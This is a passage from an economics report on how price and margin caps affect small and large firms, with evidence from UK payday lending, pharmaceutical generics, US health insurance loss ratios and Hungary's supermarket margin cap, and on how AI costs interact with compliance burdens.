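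Many more lenders survived than the Financial Conduct Authority had forecast. *High-cost credit* (2017), its review of the cap's first two years, reported that 144 firms had permission to offer the loans and about 30 were actively lending in December 2016. The three largest lenders made over 65% of loans in 2012. Their combined share had fallen by the time the cap began and fell again over the next two years, as several smaller lenders grew, including some new entrants. Interest and charges on a typical loan also fell, from more than £100 before the cap to about £60 afterwards, which saved customers about £150 million a year in total.

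Lenders with shops did worse than online lenders. More of them stayed than the FCA expected, but the number of shops offering payday loans dropped sharply after 2013. Industry representatives blamed fixed costs such as rent. Lenders of both kinds were still fragile, and the FCA noted that many were unprofitable and several were trying to sell their businesses. The lenders hurt most were therefore those with the highest fixed cost per loan, who were not always the smallest.

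It is difficult to say how much of this the cap caused. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had taken over consumer credit in April 2014 and limited how often lenders could extend a loan or try to collect repayments from a borrower's bank account. It also checked every lender before authorising it, and 188 firms withdrew their applications. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Payday lending market investigation* (2015) found that four of the 11 major lenders stopped issuing loans during 2014, before the cap took effect, and that revenue fell by about 27% over the first nine months of that year. After collecting new data, the FCA concluded in its *Detailed rules for the price cap on high-cost short-term credit* (2014) that more lenders were already losing money than it had realised, and that the cap would drive out fewer than it had first estimated. Some of the early exits may still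 have been a response to the cap, since the government had announced it in November 2013. The 2017 review did not try to separate the cap's effect from that of the other rules.

A lender that outlasted its rivals in Colorado could expect to gain many of their customers, but in Britain much of the business disappeared. About 1.7 million people there took out 10.3 million payday loans in 2013, compared with 760,000 people and 3.6 million loans in 2016. The market shrank partly because lenders advertised less and tightened their standards, and partly because fewer people applied.

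Two of the largest British payday lenders later failed or left the market. Wonga had become the country's biggest, according to BusinessLIVE's *UK's payday lender Wonga collapses with 'few tears shed'* (2018). Credit Strategy reported on 31 August 2018 that its rival QuickQuid had overtaken it by the time it went into administration, a form of insolvency in which outside accountants take control. QuickQuid's American owner closed the business in October 2019, citing "regulatory uncertainty".

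The main cause of Wonga's collapse was compensation for loans it should not have made. Hughes (2019), in *How people power brought down the payday lenders*, calls these claims the "widely accepted" reason. Hughes also reports that QuickQuid received 10,400 complaints in 2018. As The Conversation pointed out, the cap made matters worse by cutting into profits just as claims on older loans arrived. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Wonga enters administration* (2018, later updated) puts the payment to unsecured creditors at about £23 million, or 4.3 pence per pound owed, which implies total claims of more than £500 million.

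The average-cost formula leaves out liabilities of this kind. A lender that had made millions of loans faced a correspondingly large number of claims, so its size gave it little protection. The British case is evidence against the prediction that a cap strengthens incumbents, but the evidence is weaker because the largest lenders had so much past misconduct to pay for.

### Generic drugs in countries with strict price rules

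A cap can also protect an incumbent by discouraging rivals from entering. Drug markets offer a test because a patent gives one company a temporary monopoly, after which others may sell copies, known as generics. In another invented example, the original brand sells for $100 a pack and a generic costs $60 a pack to supply, including fixed costs. The generic can sell at $70, a 30% discount. If the regulator has already cut the brand's price to $65, the generic can offer at most about 8% off without losing money, which may be too little to persuade pharmacists or patients to switch.

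Danzon and Chao (2000), in *Prices, Competition and Regulation in Pharmaceuticals*, tested whether this happens, using data from IMS, a market research company, on drugs sold through retail pharmacies in seven countries between October 1991 and September 1992. Manufacturers in the United States could set their own prices. Britain, Canada and Germany had moderate controls. Danzon and Chao classed France, Italy and Japan as strict. France and Italy regulated manufacturers' prices directly, and Japan regulated them through health insurance reimbursement.

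They matched drugs across countries by active ingredient and averaged the price of each over the original brand and its generics. They then ran a regression to estimate how price varied with each of several factors while holding the others constant. The factors included the drug's age, the number of the seven countries that sold it and the number of generic competitors. Both price and the number of competitors were in logarithms, so the result for competitors is an elasticity, the percentage change in price that goes with a 1% increase in competitors. Each country's figure in the table below is the US estimate plus that country's difference from it, converted into the effect of doubling the number of competitors.

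| Country | Price rules | Elasticity | Price when competitors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free | −0.57 | 32% lower |
| Canada | Moderate | −0.47 | 28% lower |
| Germany | Moderate | −0.34 | 21% lower |
| Britain | Moderate | −0.25 | 16% lower |
| France | Strict | +0.08 | 6% higher |
| Japan | Strict | +0.11 | 8% higher |
| Italy | Strict | +0.19 | 14% higher |

(Danzon and Chao describe the American result as a 56.7% fall in price for a doubling of competitors, but this treats the elasticity as a simple percentage.)

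More generic competitors were associated with clearly lower prices in the four countries with free or moderate pricing and slightly higher prices in the three countries with strict regulation. The study tests whether each country's elasticity differs from that of the United States, not whether it differs from zero, so the small positive estimates are best taken as showing no useful price competition. Danzon and Chao's explanation is that strict regulation lowers the original brand's price over time. Many of the rival products in those countries are then licensed versions of the brand, or slightly altered old drugs that manufacturers launch to obtain a higher regulated price.

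One reason for caution is that the study compares seven countries at one time, and they differ in much more than price rules. Companies also choose where to compete, so if they prefer drugs with generous regulated prices, high prices and many competitors will appear together even if competition lowers prices a little. The data are list prices, which leave out some discounts, and Danzon and Chao say this makes generic competition in Britain look weaker than it was. The drug company Pfizer funded the research through a grant to the University of Pennsylvania.

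The journal version of the study, *Does Regulation Drive Out Competition in Pharmaceutical Markets?*, found that pharmacy regulation also weakened competition in France, Germany and Italy. A later study, Danzon and Furukawa's *Cross-National Evidence on Generic Pharmaceuticals*, gives such rules a larger role. It attributes strong generic competition in the United States to pharmacists being allowed to switch patients to cheap generics and having a financial reason to do so. If pharmacists elsewhere had similar incentives, a country could cap prices and still have vigorous generic competition. Competition could also be weak without caps if doctors chose the brand and pharmacists had to follow. The later study therefore qualifies the original finding but does not overturn it.

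Drugs were cheaper in the strict countries than in America despite weak competition. Danzon and Chao also compared overall price levels, using American buying patterns as weights. French prices were 32% below American ones, Italian prices 13% below and Japanese prices 12% below. Among the less regulated countries, Germany's prices were 25% higher than America's, while Britain's were 17% lower. French patients and insurers paid less than American ones even though generics added little competition for French incumbents, whose prices the government had already brought down.

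A price cap meant to limit AI-driven profits removes a new firm's reason to enter if it brings the incumbent's price close to the new firm's average cost. This effect would be strongest where customers are reluctant to switch and a newcomer needs a big discount to win them. The drug evidence is about newcomers and incumbents rather than small and large firms, because generic makers can be large companies.

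### When closing a firm saves money

Competition can also force a high-cost firm to close. Suppose a second large firm, also with an average cost of $72, enters the market in the two-firm example. The two large firms undercut each other until the price settles at about $80, and the small firm loses the same $5 a unit as it did under the cap. If the cap matches the price that competition would have produced, it does the small firm no additional harm.

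Closure can also save resources. If the large firm takes over the small firm's 50,000 customers, it can serve them at its running cost of $71.32 a unit, and the industry pays one AI bill rather than two. That saves $684,000 a year. Mark Ferrandino, the Colorado House speaker who sponsored the 2010 reform, made a similar point when he told American Banker, "We didn't need a payday loan store on every corner."

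The argument is weaker when customers value what the small firm offers. Suppose they would pay $15 more to deal with it than with the large firm. In a competitive market with a price of $80, the small firm could charge up to $95, which is $10 above its cost. The cap forbids that. If the firm closes as a result, the industry saves $13.68 a unit, while customers lose something worth $15 to them. The payday borrowers whom the FCA doubted could move online were in a similar position, because a uniform cap threatened the shops they relied on. (The FCA judged that many borrowers with the poorest credit would be better off without the loans, an argument that would not apply to bookkeeping.)

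When products differ, competition drives out high-cost firms whose customers will not pay extra for what they sell. A price cap can also drive out high-cost firms whose customers would pay extra, unless the regulator knows enough to set different caps for different kinds of service.

Where one firm dominates, a cap may also increase how much customers buy, because a monopolist keeps its price high by selling less. If demand is 200,000 units minus 1,000 for each dollar of price, and each unit costs the monopolist $72, its most profitable price is $136, at which it sells 64,000 units. A cap of $80 raises sales to 120,000. The monopolist's profit drops from about $4.1 million to $960,000, but it still earns $8 on every unit and has no reason to leave the market. The same price cut that benefits customers would put a small rival with a cost of $85 a unit out of business, although that rival would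 have done well at $136.

The larger market might bring the small firm enough additional customers to reach the volume it needs. This is possible in the example with a 79,000-unit break-even point, but a firm that is losing money on each sale may not be able to wait.

The evidence on output is mixed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported that the number of payday borrowers rose in some places with long-standing caps, such as Florida, apparently because cheaper loans attracted more people. In Colorado, the number fell by 7%. The FCA's final estimate for Britain, in *FCA confirms price cap rules for payday lenders*, was that 7% of borrowers, or some 70,000 people, might lose access to the loans. Lending costs more when the borrower is likely to default, so a cap that was well above the cost of serving most customers was below the cost of serving the riskiest. A cap increases output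 only where the capped price is still above the cost of the additional sales.

### Does AI raise or lower the size a firm needs?

In the two-firm example, AI creates the cost gap between the firms because it has a large fixed yearly cost. Software companies often sell it differently. If an AI company instead charged each firm $4 a unit, both firms would have a cost of $75.32 a unit. A cap at the average cost plus 10% would be $82.85, and each firm would earn $7.53 a unit, so the mechanism in this section would no longer apply.

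Most firms would still have some fixed costs, such as training staff, checking the AI's work and getting legal advice. If these came to $100,000 a year for each firm, they would add 10 cents a unit to the large firm's cost and $2 to the small firm's. The small firm would still earn more than $5 a unit under a cap at the average plus 10%. Its survival depends on how much of the cost of AI is fixed and how that part compares with the margin the regulator allows.

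There is some evidence that AI makes it easier to start small. Fruits and Stout base their case for small firms partly on a 2025 study by Junhui Jeff Cai and colleagues, who compared business registrations before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, more first-time founders and founders with few resources started businesses, and new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams.

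Minimum viable scale, the smallest output at which a firm can cover its costs, depends on the price as well as the technology. In the two-firm example, a firm using AI breaks even at about 24,000 units if the price is $100 and at about 79,000 if it is $80. The small firm's cost fell from $90 to $85 when it adopted AI, but it was still in a worse position than before, because the large firm's cost fell further and the regulator based the cap mainly on the large firm. A wave of new small firms at today's prices would therefore not prove that they could survive a cap. Registration data also record when firms start, not how long they last.

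Surveys suggest that some fixed costs remain. Fruits and Stout cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which found that about 31% of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries had used generative AI by 2024. Of the firms that had not, 54% mentioned legal or data-privacy concerns and 50% a lack of skills. Hiring a lawyer or training a bookkeeper costs much the same whether a firm has 50 clients or 5,000. However, the most common reason, given by 57%, was that AI did not suit the firm's work, a reason unrelated to scale.

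The gap between large and small firms appears modest so far. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, finance executives' answers implied that AI would raise labour productivity in 2026 by only about 0.8 percentage points more at larger firms than at smaller ones. If labour were a firm's only cost and this difference repeated every year, two firms that started equal would take about 12 years to develop a 10% gap. The 17% gap in the invented example is much larger than any these executives report. But an economy-wide average can hide much wider gaps in particular trades, especially those where AI can take over most of the work.

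To settle the question, researchers would need the full cost of supplying a unit at small and large firms in the same trade, before and after they adopted AI. That cost should include the subscription and the hours staff spend checking and correcting the AI's output. The most informative cases would be AI companies that switched from a flat yearly fee to a charge for each use, or the reverse. If small firms' costs moved closer to large firms' after a switch to charging by use, and the gap widened again after a switch back, that would show that the pricing of AI matters more than the technology. Researchers could also follow firms for several years to see whether small ones gained or lost market share in trades that use AI heavily, compared with trades that do not.

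Accounting would be a good place to start. Another study that Fruits and Stout cite, by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, found that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week and closed monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Comparing the cost of each set of accounts at two-person practices and national chains would show whether a cap based on average cost would leave the small practices any profit.

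## Limits on profit margins

A margin cap seems to avoid the difficulty of setting one price for firms with unequal costs, because each firm's limit depends on its own costs. Governments have used two versions. A cost-plus cap limits profit to a percentage of everything a firm spends to supply a unit. A mark-up cap limits the gap between what a business pays for a product and what it charges, and that gap has to cover wages, rent and other overheads as well as any profit.

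### Profit as a share of cost

Under a cost-plus cap,

highest legal price = average cost × (1 + m)

where m is the permitted profit as a share of cost. Suppose m is 10%. In the two-firm example, the large firm's average cost with AI is $72, so it can charge at most $79.20. The small firm, with a cost of $85, may charge $93.50, but it will find no buyers at that price if customers see no difference between the two products. If it matches its rival's $79.20, it loses $5.80 a unit.

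The higher limit does help if customers would pay $15 more to deal with the small firm. They would then accept a price of up to $94.20, so the $93.50 limit costs the firm at most $0.70 per sale.

Firms that earn less than the limit also keep what they save. Suppose a small firm charges $93 for something that costs it $90. If AI lowers that cost to $85, the firm can still charge $93 and keep the whole $5, because its $8 profit is only 9.4% of its cost, which is below the limit.

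A firm at the limit earns a total profit of m times its total spending, so it has the same reason not to cut its costs as the bookkeeper under a margin cap. With AI, the large firm's price falls by 20%, from $99 to $79.20, and its maximum legal profit falls from $9 to $7.20 a unit. Adopting AI therefore raises its total profit only if the elasticity of demand for its product is above 1.

A firm with close rivals usually faces an elasticity well above that, because lowering its price wins customers from them. A dominant firm may not, and it could earn more by not adopting AI. Small firms might then benefit. If the large firm stays at $99, the small one can adopt AI, charge up to $93.50 and undercut it. The cap would protect the small firm by discouraging its rival from becoming more efficient, and customers would pay far more than the roughly $80 that two efficient firms would charge if they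 competed.

### The gap between buying and selling prices

A mark-up cap does not account for overheads. Suppose a supermarket and a village shop each buy a jar of coffee for $10, with overheads of $1.50 a jar at the supermarket and $2.50 at the village shop. With a 10% cap, both can charge $11, so the supermarket loses 50 cents on each jar and the village shop loses $1.50. Both might keep selling coffee to attract shoppers who buy other things, but the supermarket has thousands of other products on which to make up the loss. If the village shop also pays its supplier more, say $10.50, it may legally charge $11.55, but that helps little if its customers can easily reach the supermarket.

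Under a 10% mark-up cap, how much a shop gains from AI depends on which cost the AI reduces. If software that plans staff shifts cuts a supermarket's overhead from $1.50 to $1.20 a jar, the supermarket keeps all 30 cents, because the cap doesn't depend on overhead. If an AI system negotiates the purchase price down from $10 to $9, the highest legal price falls from $11 to $9.90, and the most the supermarket can earn over the purchase price falls from $1 to 90 cents. The cap therefore weakens the incentive to negotiate lower purchase prices but not the incentive to cut overhead.

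### American health insurance

The best evidence on how firms respond to such a rule comes from US health insurance. An insurer in effect buys medical care and resells it as coverage. The Affordable Care Act, the health reform that Congress passed in 2010, limits the gap between what it pays and what it charges. Since 2011, insurers have had to calculate

medical loss ratio = (medical claims + spending on improving care) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

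US health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on care for plans that individuals and small employers buy, and 85% for large employers' plans. An insurer that falls short refunds the difference. For example, an insurer that collects $100 in premiums and provides $75 of care owes a $5 rebate under the 80% rule (Healthcare Economist, *What was the impact of regulating markups for US health insurance?*, 2023). The 20% or 15% of premiums left over must cover overhead as well as profit. These limits are equivalent to mark-ups of 25% and 17.6% on claims.

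Insurers calculate the medical loss ratio separately for each state and type of customer, averaged over three years. The rule constrains insurers in some of these markets. Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026) puts rebates at $957.6 million for 2023 and $1.64 billion for 2024, when 8.6 million customers received about $192 each.

The invented figures below show what an insurer exactly at the 80% threshold gains from AI, before taxes and the cost of the AI.

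| For each $100 of premiums | Claims | Overhead | Rebate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80 | $12 | $0 | $8 |
| AI cuts overhead by $4 | $80 | $8 | $0 | $12 |
| AI cuts claims by $4 | $76 | $12 | $4 | $8 |

The insurer keeps every dollar it saves on overhead but refunds every dollar it saves on medical care. Over time it may gain from higher claims. If claims rise from $80 to $84 and the insurer can raise its premium from $100 to $105, the amount left for overhead and profit rises from $20 to $21. KFF's *Health Insurer Financial Performance in 2024* points out that a given percentage margin is worth more dollars when health spending is higher.

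In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019), Cicala, Lieber and Marone tested whether the rule raised costs. They used its introduction as a natural experiment, since some insurers were already above the threshold while others were far below it. Insurers below it could comply by lowering premiums or paying out more in claims. Claims rose nearly one for one with an insurer's distance below the threshold. The increase was 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, according to the 2017 working-paper version, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, and premiums did not change. Insurers mostly met the ratio by spending more on claims, so the rule did not deliver the lower premiums that Congress wanted.

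An insurer with unusually low claims one year tends to return to normal the next, which would produce a similar pattern without any rule. Looking at several years before and after the change helps to separate this tendency from the rule's effect. The study's *Online Appendices* (2018) show yearly estimates for group insurers from 2005 to 2013, with a small rise after the rule began.

Higher claims are not necessarily waste. Patients may have received more care, or insurers may have bargained less hard with hospitals and paid more for the same care. Cicala and colleagues do not judge whether society gained or lost overall. They note that even if the whole increase went to hospitals and doctors as higher prices, a full account would have to include what insurers saved by negotiating less. The study covers bargaining and spending before modern AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. Its findings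 suggest that an insurer below the threshold would have little reason to pay for AI that makes treatment cheaper.

### How AI spending counts under the ratio

Federal reporting rules classify an insurer's spending by its purpose, so the treatment of an AI system depends on what it does. A system that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines could count as improving care, which would raise the insurer's medical loss ratio. Spending on claims processing or on work aimed mainly at containing costs does not count, so an AI system for either comes out of the 20% or 15% of premiums left for administration and profit.

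S&P Global (2026) reports that some health insurers are using AI to help them decide claims more strictly and avoid paying more than they owe. Their AI spending counts as overhead, while any reduction in claims payments lowers the ratio of claims to premiums.

Insurers well above the minimum can keep the reduction in claims. If an insurer pays out 90% of large-employer premiums, AI could cut its claims by 5% of premiums before it owed any rebate. Becker's *Payers ranked by 2025 medical loss ratios* lists company-wide figures for the largest insurers, from 84.4% at Cigna to 91.9% at Centene. Most were close to 90%, after increases in medical costs. These figures combine several kinds of insurance, including government programmes, and leave out the adjustments in the legal formula, so they cannot show which markets are near the limit. They suggest that much of the saving from AI in claims handling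 could currently become profit despite the cap.

### Small insurers and insurer-owned clinics

A few expensive patients can change a small insurer's total claims enough to swing its ratio widely. Without an allowance for this, the insurer would pay rebates in lucky years and bear the losses in unlucky ones. Federal rules therefore excuse an insurer from rebates in a market where it covers fewer than 1,000 people for a full year. Above that size, they add percentage points to the ratio, falling from 8.3 at 1,000 people to 2.6 at 10,000 and zero from 75,000. Plans with high deductibles get a larger adjustment.

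The allowance is meant to correct for luck, not for economies of scale. Suppose premiums are $6,000 a year, which leaves an insurer $1,200 per customer for overhead and profit, and an AI claims system costs $3 million a year. The system costs $3 per customer for an insurer with a million customers and $300 for one with 10,000. The allowance of 2.6 percentage points gives the small insurer another $156 per customer, about half of what the system costs it.

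Before the rule took effect, researchers expected that it might drive insurers out. Jean Abraham and Pinar Karaca-Mandic estimated in 2011 that 29% of insurers' state-level businesses in the individual market fell below the 80% threshold, and that these covered 32% of the market's customers. Federal officials temporarily lowered the threshold in several states to avoid disruption, including to 65% in Maine, where a large insurer had indicated that it might leave.

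However, an estimate of which insurers fall below the minimum ratio does not show which will leave the market, since insurers could also respond by paying more claims, as Cicala and colleagues found they did. Many insurers later left the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, particularly between 2016 and 2018, but most of them had been losing money because claims were too high, so the minimum ratio did not constrain them. The evidence that the ratio itself made insurance markets more concentrated is therefore weak.

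A stronger argument is that the rule favours large insurers that own clinics and pharmacies. Suppose an insurer with $100 of premiums pays $75 in claims, of which $25 goes to a clinic it owns. If the rule requires it to spend 80% of premiums on claims, it owes a $5 rebate. If the clinic raises its charge to $30, claims reach $80 and the rebate disappears. The insurer's parent company keeps the $5 as clinic profit, which the ratio does not limit. An insurer that owns no clinics would pay the extra $5 to an outside provider.

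A 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Daniel Arnold and Brent Fulton found that UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, paid doctors' practices belonging to its sister company, Optum, 17% more on average than other practices. The difference was 61% where the insurer had at least a quarter of the market. This pattern would be expected if the company were moving profit to Optum, where the medical loss ratio does not limit it, but it does not prove a motive. The practices may differ in ways that affect prices, and UnitedHealth disputes the findings.

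AI could make owning clinics more valuable to insurers. If AI halves the time a doctor spends on notes, the clinic's costs fall while its charges, and therefore the insurer's ratio, stay the same. The parent company that owns both can keep the saving. An insurer without clinics gains only if it negotiates a lower price, and even then it must refund the difference if it is at the threshold. This is an inference from how the ratio works, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

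### Hungary's supermarket cap

Hungary capped supermarkets' mark-ups from 17 March 2025 until 8 December 2026. The rule began with 30 basic foods, including meat, dairy products, flour, sugar and oil. Retailers could add at most 10% to the purchase price, or their average margin in January 2025 if that was lower. According to Portfolio's *Details of the retail store margin freeze revealed* (2025), the cap applied to businesses that mainly sold food and had turnover above 1 billion forints (about €2.5 million) in 2023, so smaller shops were exempt.

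In May 2025 the government added a 15% limit on 30 categories of drugstore products. NKFH's official guidance, *Gyakran ismételt kérdések és válaszok* (2025), told retailers to apply the limit separately in each shop. The government later announced 13 more product categories. It renewed the rules several times before making them permanent in May 2026 (Vimal, *EU takes Hungary to court over margin caps on retail products*, 2026). Retailers also had to keep selling as much as before the rules, so they could not respond by removing capped products from their shelves.

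A 10% mark-up is far below what a supermarket needs on an average product. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Inflation Report* (2026) examines the 2025 accounts of four large chains, which had a combined margin of 31% of sales. They paid about 69 forints for goods that they sold for 100, a mark-up of 45%. With mark-ups capped at 10%, they could charge at most 75.90 forints for the same goods, or 24% less. The European Commission calculated that the average food margin was 30% but profit was only 3% to 4%, because staff, buildings and transport take up the rest. It argued that the cap forced retailers to sell at a loss.

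Prices of the capped products dropped sharply, by 20–24% for food and more than 27% for drugstore goods, according to Hungarian government figures reported by RetailDetail. These figures are plausible given the arithmetic above. GKI, a Hungarian economic research institute, found that some prices had fallen by more than 50% while others had barely changed or had risen, according to Trade magazin's *GKI analysis*. The cap had little effect where competition had already pushed the mark-up below 10%.

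The central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank, estimates that the cap initially lowered consumer prices by 1.4 percentage points. GKI cites government data that the first 30 foods made up about 6% of household spending, so a 20–24% fall in their prices would lower the overall price level by 1.2% to 1.4%, which is consistent with the bank's estimate. Food prices continued to fall into 2026, but the bank attributes much of that decline to an oversupply of milk and pork in the EU and to a stronger forint.

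### Who paid for the lower prices

The accounts of the four chains (Aldi, Auchan, Penny Market and Spar) suggest that they recovered most of the money. Their combined margin was 31.0% in 2025, within the previous five years' range of 30.9% to 31.8%. Margins rose at two of the chains and fell at the other two. Their combined operating loss fell from 33.6 billion forints in 2024 to 20.9 billion in 2025, and one company accounted for more than 80% of it.

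The government said that retailers had often made up for the cap by raising prices on other products, but the bank disagrees. After the first drop, the prices of capped and uncapped products moved in similar ways, so the bank thinks the chains mainly negotiated lower purchase prices on uncapped products, reduced other costs and became more efficient. This fits the incentives of a mark-up cap, since a chain must lower its selling price when it buys capped milk for less, but keeps what it saves on uncapped biscuits. However, the bank based its explanation on company accounts and price data rather than supply contracts, and it did not yet have results for Lidl and Tesco, two of the six largest international chains.

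Hungary's margin cap had a noticeable effect on Spar. It covered more than 700 of the company's products and cost it about €30 million in 2025 and an estimated €40 million in 2026, according to News.at's *Ungarn schafft Handelsspannen-Deckel für Supermärkte ab* (2026). Hungary's special tax on retailers cost Spar roughly twice as much. Foreign chains pay 4.5% of their turnover, while Hungarian franchise chains and other domestic retailers pay between 0% and 0.15%. Any loss of sales by foreign supermarkets could therefore be due more to the tax than to the margin cap.

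The bank says that the chains used their bargaining power to shift much of the cost to wholesalers and manufacturers, though the stronger forint and cheaper raw materials may have largely offset it. Small suppliers would have been the least able to refuse a lower price. The bank does not separate them from large ones, but farmers and small businesses were among those who asked for the cap to be removed, according to Finance Minister András Kármán, quoted in Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Lifts Retail Markup Caps on Food and Nonfood Products* (2026).

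### Small shops under the Hungarian cap

The exemption spared small shops the paperwork and the legal limit, but they still had to compete with supermarkets that had cut their prices. A shop that sold milk for 100 forints now had to compete with a supermarket selling it for 76. The effect depended on whether customers could get to a supermarket, so distance gives some protection to shops that are the only one in their town or village. The Coop group, a network of Hungarian-owned shops, operates in more than 1,400 towns and villages and has the only shop in over 860 of them, according to Ancsy (2026), in *Az ÁFEOSZ-COOP Szövetség üdvözli az árréscsökkentés kivezetését*.

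Coop's federation nevertheless welcomed the repeal, saying it would seriously help shops in small settlements. Some of the network's larger member companies may have been above the turnover threshold, so the federation may not have been speaking only for exempt shops. Store Insider's *OKSZ* (2026) reports that Hungary's national retail federation also said smaller traders would gain. In September 2026, Kaszás's *Utolsó utáni segélykiáltás Magyar Péterék felé* (2026) reported traders' warnings that hundreds of businesses could fail. All these groups wanted the cap to end, and none of their statements measures how many shops the cap closed.

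In the winter of 2025–26, sales at general food stores were 3.7% higher than a year earlier, before the cap, while sales at specialist food, drink and tobacco shops were 4.7% lower, according to MGFÜ (2026), a Hungarian economic development agency. This is limited evidence that cheaper staples in supermarkets drew customers away from butchers and greengrocers, because general food stores include small village shops as well as supermarkets, and specialist shops include tobacconists, whose sales may have fallen for other reasons.

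Small shops were closing rapidly before the margin cap existed. About 1,000 shops closed in 2022–23, 99% of them independent, and another 961 closed the following year, according to Andreas Christou of the research firm RetailZoom in Trade magazin's *There is light at the end of the tunnel* (2025). Inflation was very high in those years, and the government fixed the prices of some foods for part of that time. To attribute closures to the margin cap, one would need to show that independent shops closed faster after March 2025 than before, or faster near supermarkets than in remote villages.

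The threshold also affected which large businesses had to comply. The European Commission complained that the rules applied to every non-Hungarian retailer but only some Hungarian ones, according to EU Retail Platform's *Commission calls on Hungary to refrain from imposing price margin restrictions* (2026). A franchise chain, in which separate companies run shops under one brand, can stay below a turnover limit that a single company of the same total size would exceed. In June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that mandatory discounts Hungary had imposed on large food retailers in 2023 broke EU law, but left the Hungarian court to decide whether the treatment of franchises amounted to indirect discrimination (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). In July the Commission took the margin caps to the same court, arguing that they discouraged new retailers from entering Hungary. That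 would protect incumbents, especially the domestic chains that the rules did not cover.

On 24 November 2026, under a new government, parliament voted 135 to 49 to abolish the caps. The central bank had estimated in June that a repeal would reverse only about a quarter of the original price reduction, partly because competition between the chains would limit increases. It also warned that a few large retailers dominate the market, so if the leaders raise prices, others may follow. The months after 8 December will show whether prices rise and whether small shops recover the customers they say they lost.

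Serbia introduced a looser limit in September 2025, when a decree capped larger retailers' trade margins at 20% on a range of food and household products for an initial six months. Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch-Belgian owner of the Maxi supermarkets there, told investors that the rule was reducing its profits. Serbia's cap was higher than Hungary's and came only months later in the same region, so comparing independent shops in the two countries could help show whether the size of a margin cap, rather than its existence, determines how much small shops lose.

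## The cost of complying with price rules

A price rule reduces a firm's income and also adds a compliance cost, which is what the firm spends to learn, follow and document the rule. The firm has to work out the highest legal price, keep the records that justify it and deal with the regulator. Customers get nothing from this spending. If much of it is the same for every firm, the cost per unit is highest for the firms that sell the fewest units.

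### What a firm has to do

A plain price cap involves little work. The firm compares its price list with the limit and checks again when the limit changes. Under a margin cap, it also has to know what each product costs, which is difficult when products share an expense.

Suppose an accounting practice pays $60,000 a year for an AI system for bookkeeping and tax returns, and it does 1,000 bookkeeping jobs a year. Bookkeeping brings in half of the practice's revenue but accounts for 80% of its use of the system. If the practice splits the expense between the two services in proportion to revenue, it assigns $30 to each bookkeeping job. If it splits the expense in proportion to use, it assigns $48. With profit limited to 10% of cost, the highest legal price of a job is $19.80 higher under the second method. A regulator who caps only bookkeeping would have to prescribe a method, because otherwise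 firms would choose the one that assigns the most cost to the capped service. Splitting by use also requires the practice to record how much each service uses the system, which it may have had no other reason to do.

The firm may then have to file regular reports and keep its records ready for an audit. If its costs are above the cap, it can apply for an exception where the law allows one. Small firms are more likely to need an exception because their average costs are often higher, but they are less able to argue for one. SGN could take its complaint about Ofgem's cost model to the Competition and Markets Authority, but a two-person practice would struggle to pay for such an appeal.

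### Two firms with the same bill

Suppose all this work costs each firm $200,000 a year. In the two-firm example, that is 20 cents a unit for the large firm, which sells 1,000,000 units, and $4 a unit for the small one, which sells 50,000. Under the $86 cap, the small firm's profit of $1 a unit becomes a loss of $3, while the large firm's profit falls only from $14 to $13.80. Counting the expense as an allowed cost would not help the small firm much, because the combined $400,000, spread over the industry's 1.05 million units, would raise the average cost used to set the cap by only 38 cents.

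A small firm would probably have less to report, though. If compliance cost every firm $40,000 plus 16 cents a unit, the large firm would still pay $200,000, but the small firm would pay $48,000, or 96 cents a unit, leaving it 4 cents of its $1 profit on each unit.

### What American firms spend

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, provide the best measurement of regulatory cost by firm size. They identified which of the 19,636 occupational tasks in a government database involve following regulations, and used this to score how much of each occupation's work is compliance. They then applied the scores to payroll data from a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. For example, if a firm pays $1 million in wages, including $100,000 to a clerk who spends a fifth of the time on compliance, its compliance share is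 2%.

The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the narrowest definition, and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The same pattern appeared among firms within an industry and in the compliance skills requested in 14 million job advertisements.

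Large firms save by giving the work to specialists. The share of compliance spending that goes to specialists is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. The smallest firms spend a low share of wages on compliance, which could reflect either lighter rules or less frequent inspections. To separate these explanations, Trebbi and colleagues used changes in the hours of work that federal agencies expected their rules to cause and changes in the number of enforcement staff. Tasks that respond to new requirements explain 97% of the gap in compliance spending between the smallest and mid-sized firms. Spending on tasks that respond to enforcement was about the same share of wages at firms of every size.

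The smallest firms may not suffer most from compliance costs. They spend less on compliance partly because lawmakers have excused them from many rules, but they would lose that advantage under a price cap with no exemptions. Firms with a few hundred employees are too big for many exemptions and too small to have a full compliance department. If these firms are also the best placed to challenge incumbents, compliance costs could strengthen incumbents without doing much harm to the smallest businesses.

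The measure probably understates the burden on very small firms. It leaves out fees for outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys that put outside advice at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm without compliance staff probably relies on it more. The measure also leaves out the one-time expense of learning the rules, which matters most to new firms, and it cannot count the time unpaid owners spend on forms. But the measured differences are small. The gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms is about 0.6% of wages, or 0.3% of total costs if wages make up half of them. The average-cost gap in the two-firm example is far larger.

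One of the study's test cases, the CARD Act of 2009, comes close to price regulation because it limited some of the fees that American credit card issuers could charge. The share of wages going to compliance work then rose sharply at card issuers but stayed roughly flat at other lenders that do not take deposits. The Act also restricted other practices, so the fee limits may explain only part of the increase. The comparison does not separate small issuers from large ones.

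### From compliance costs to concentration

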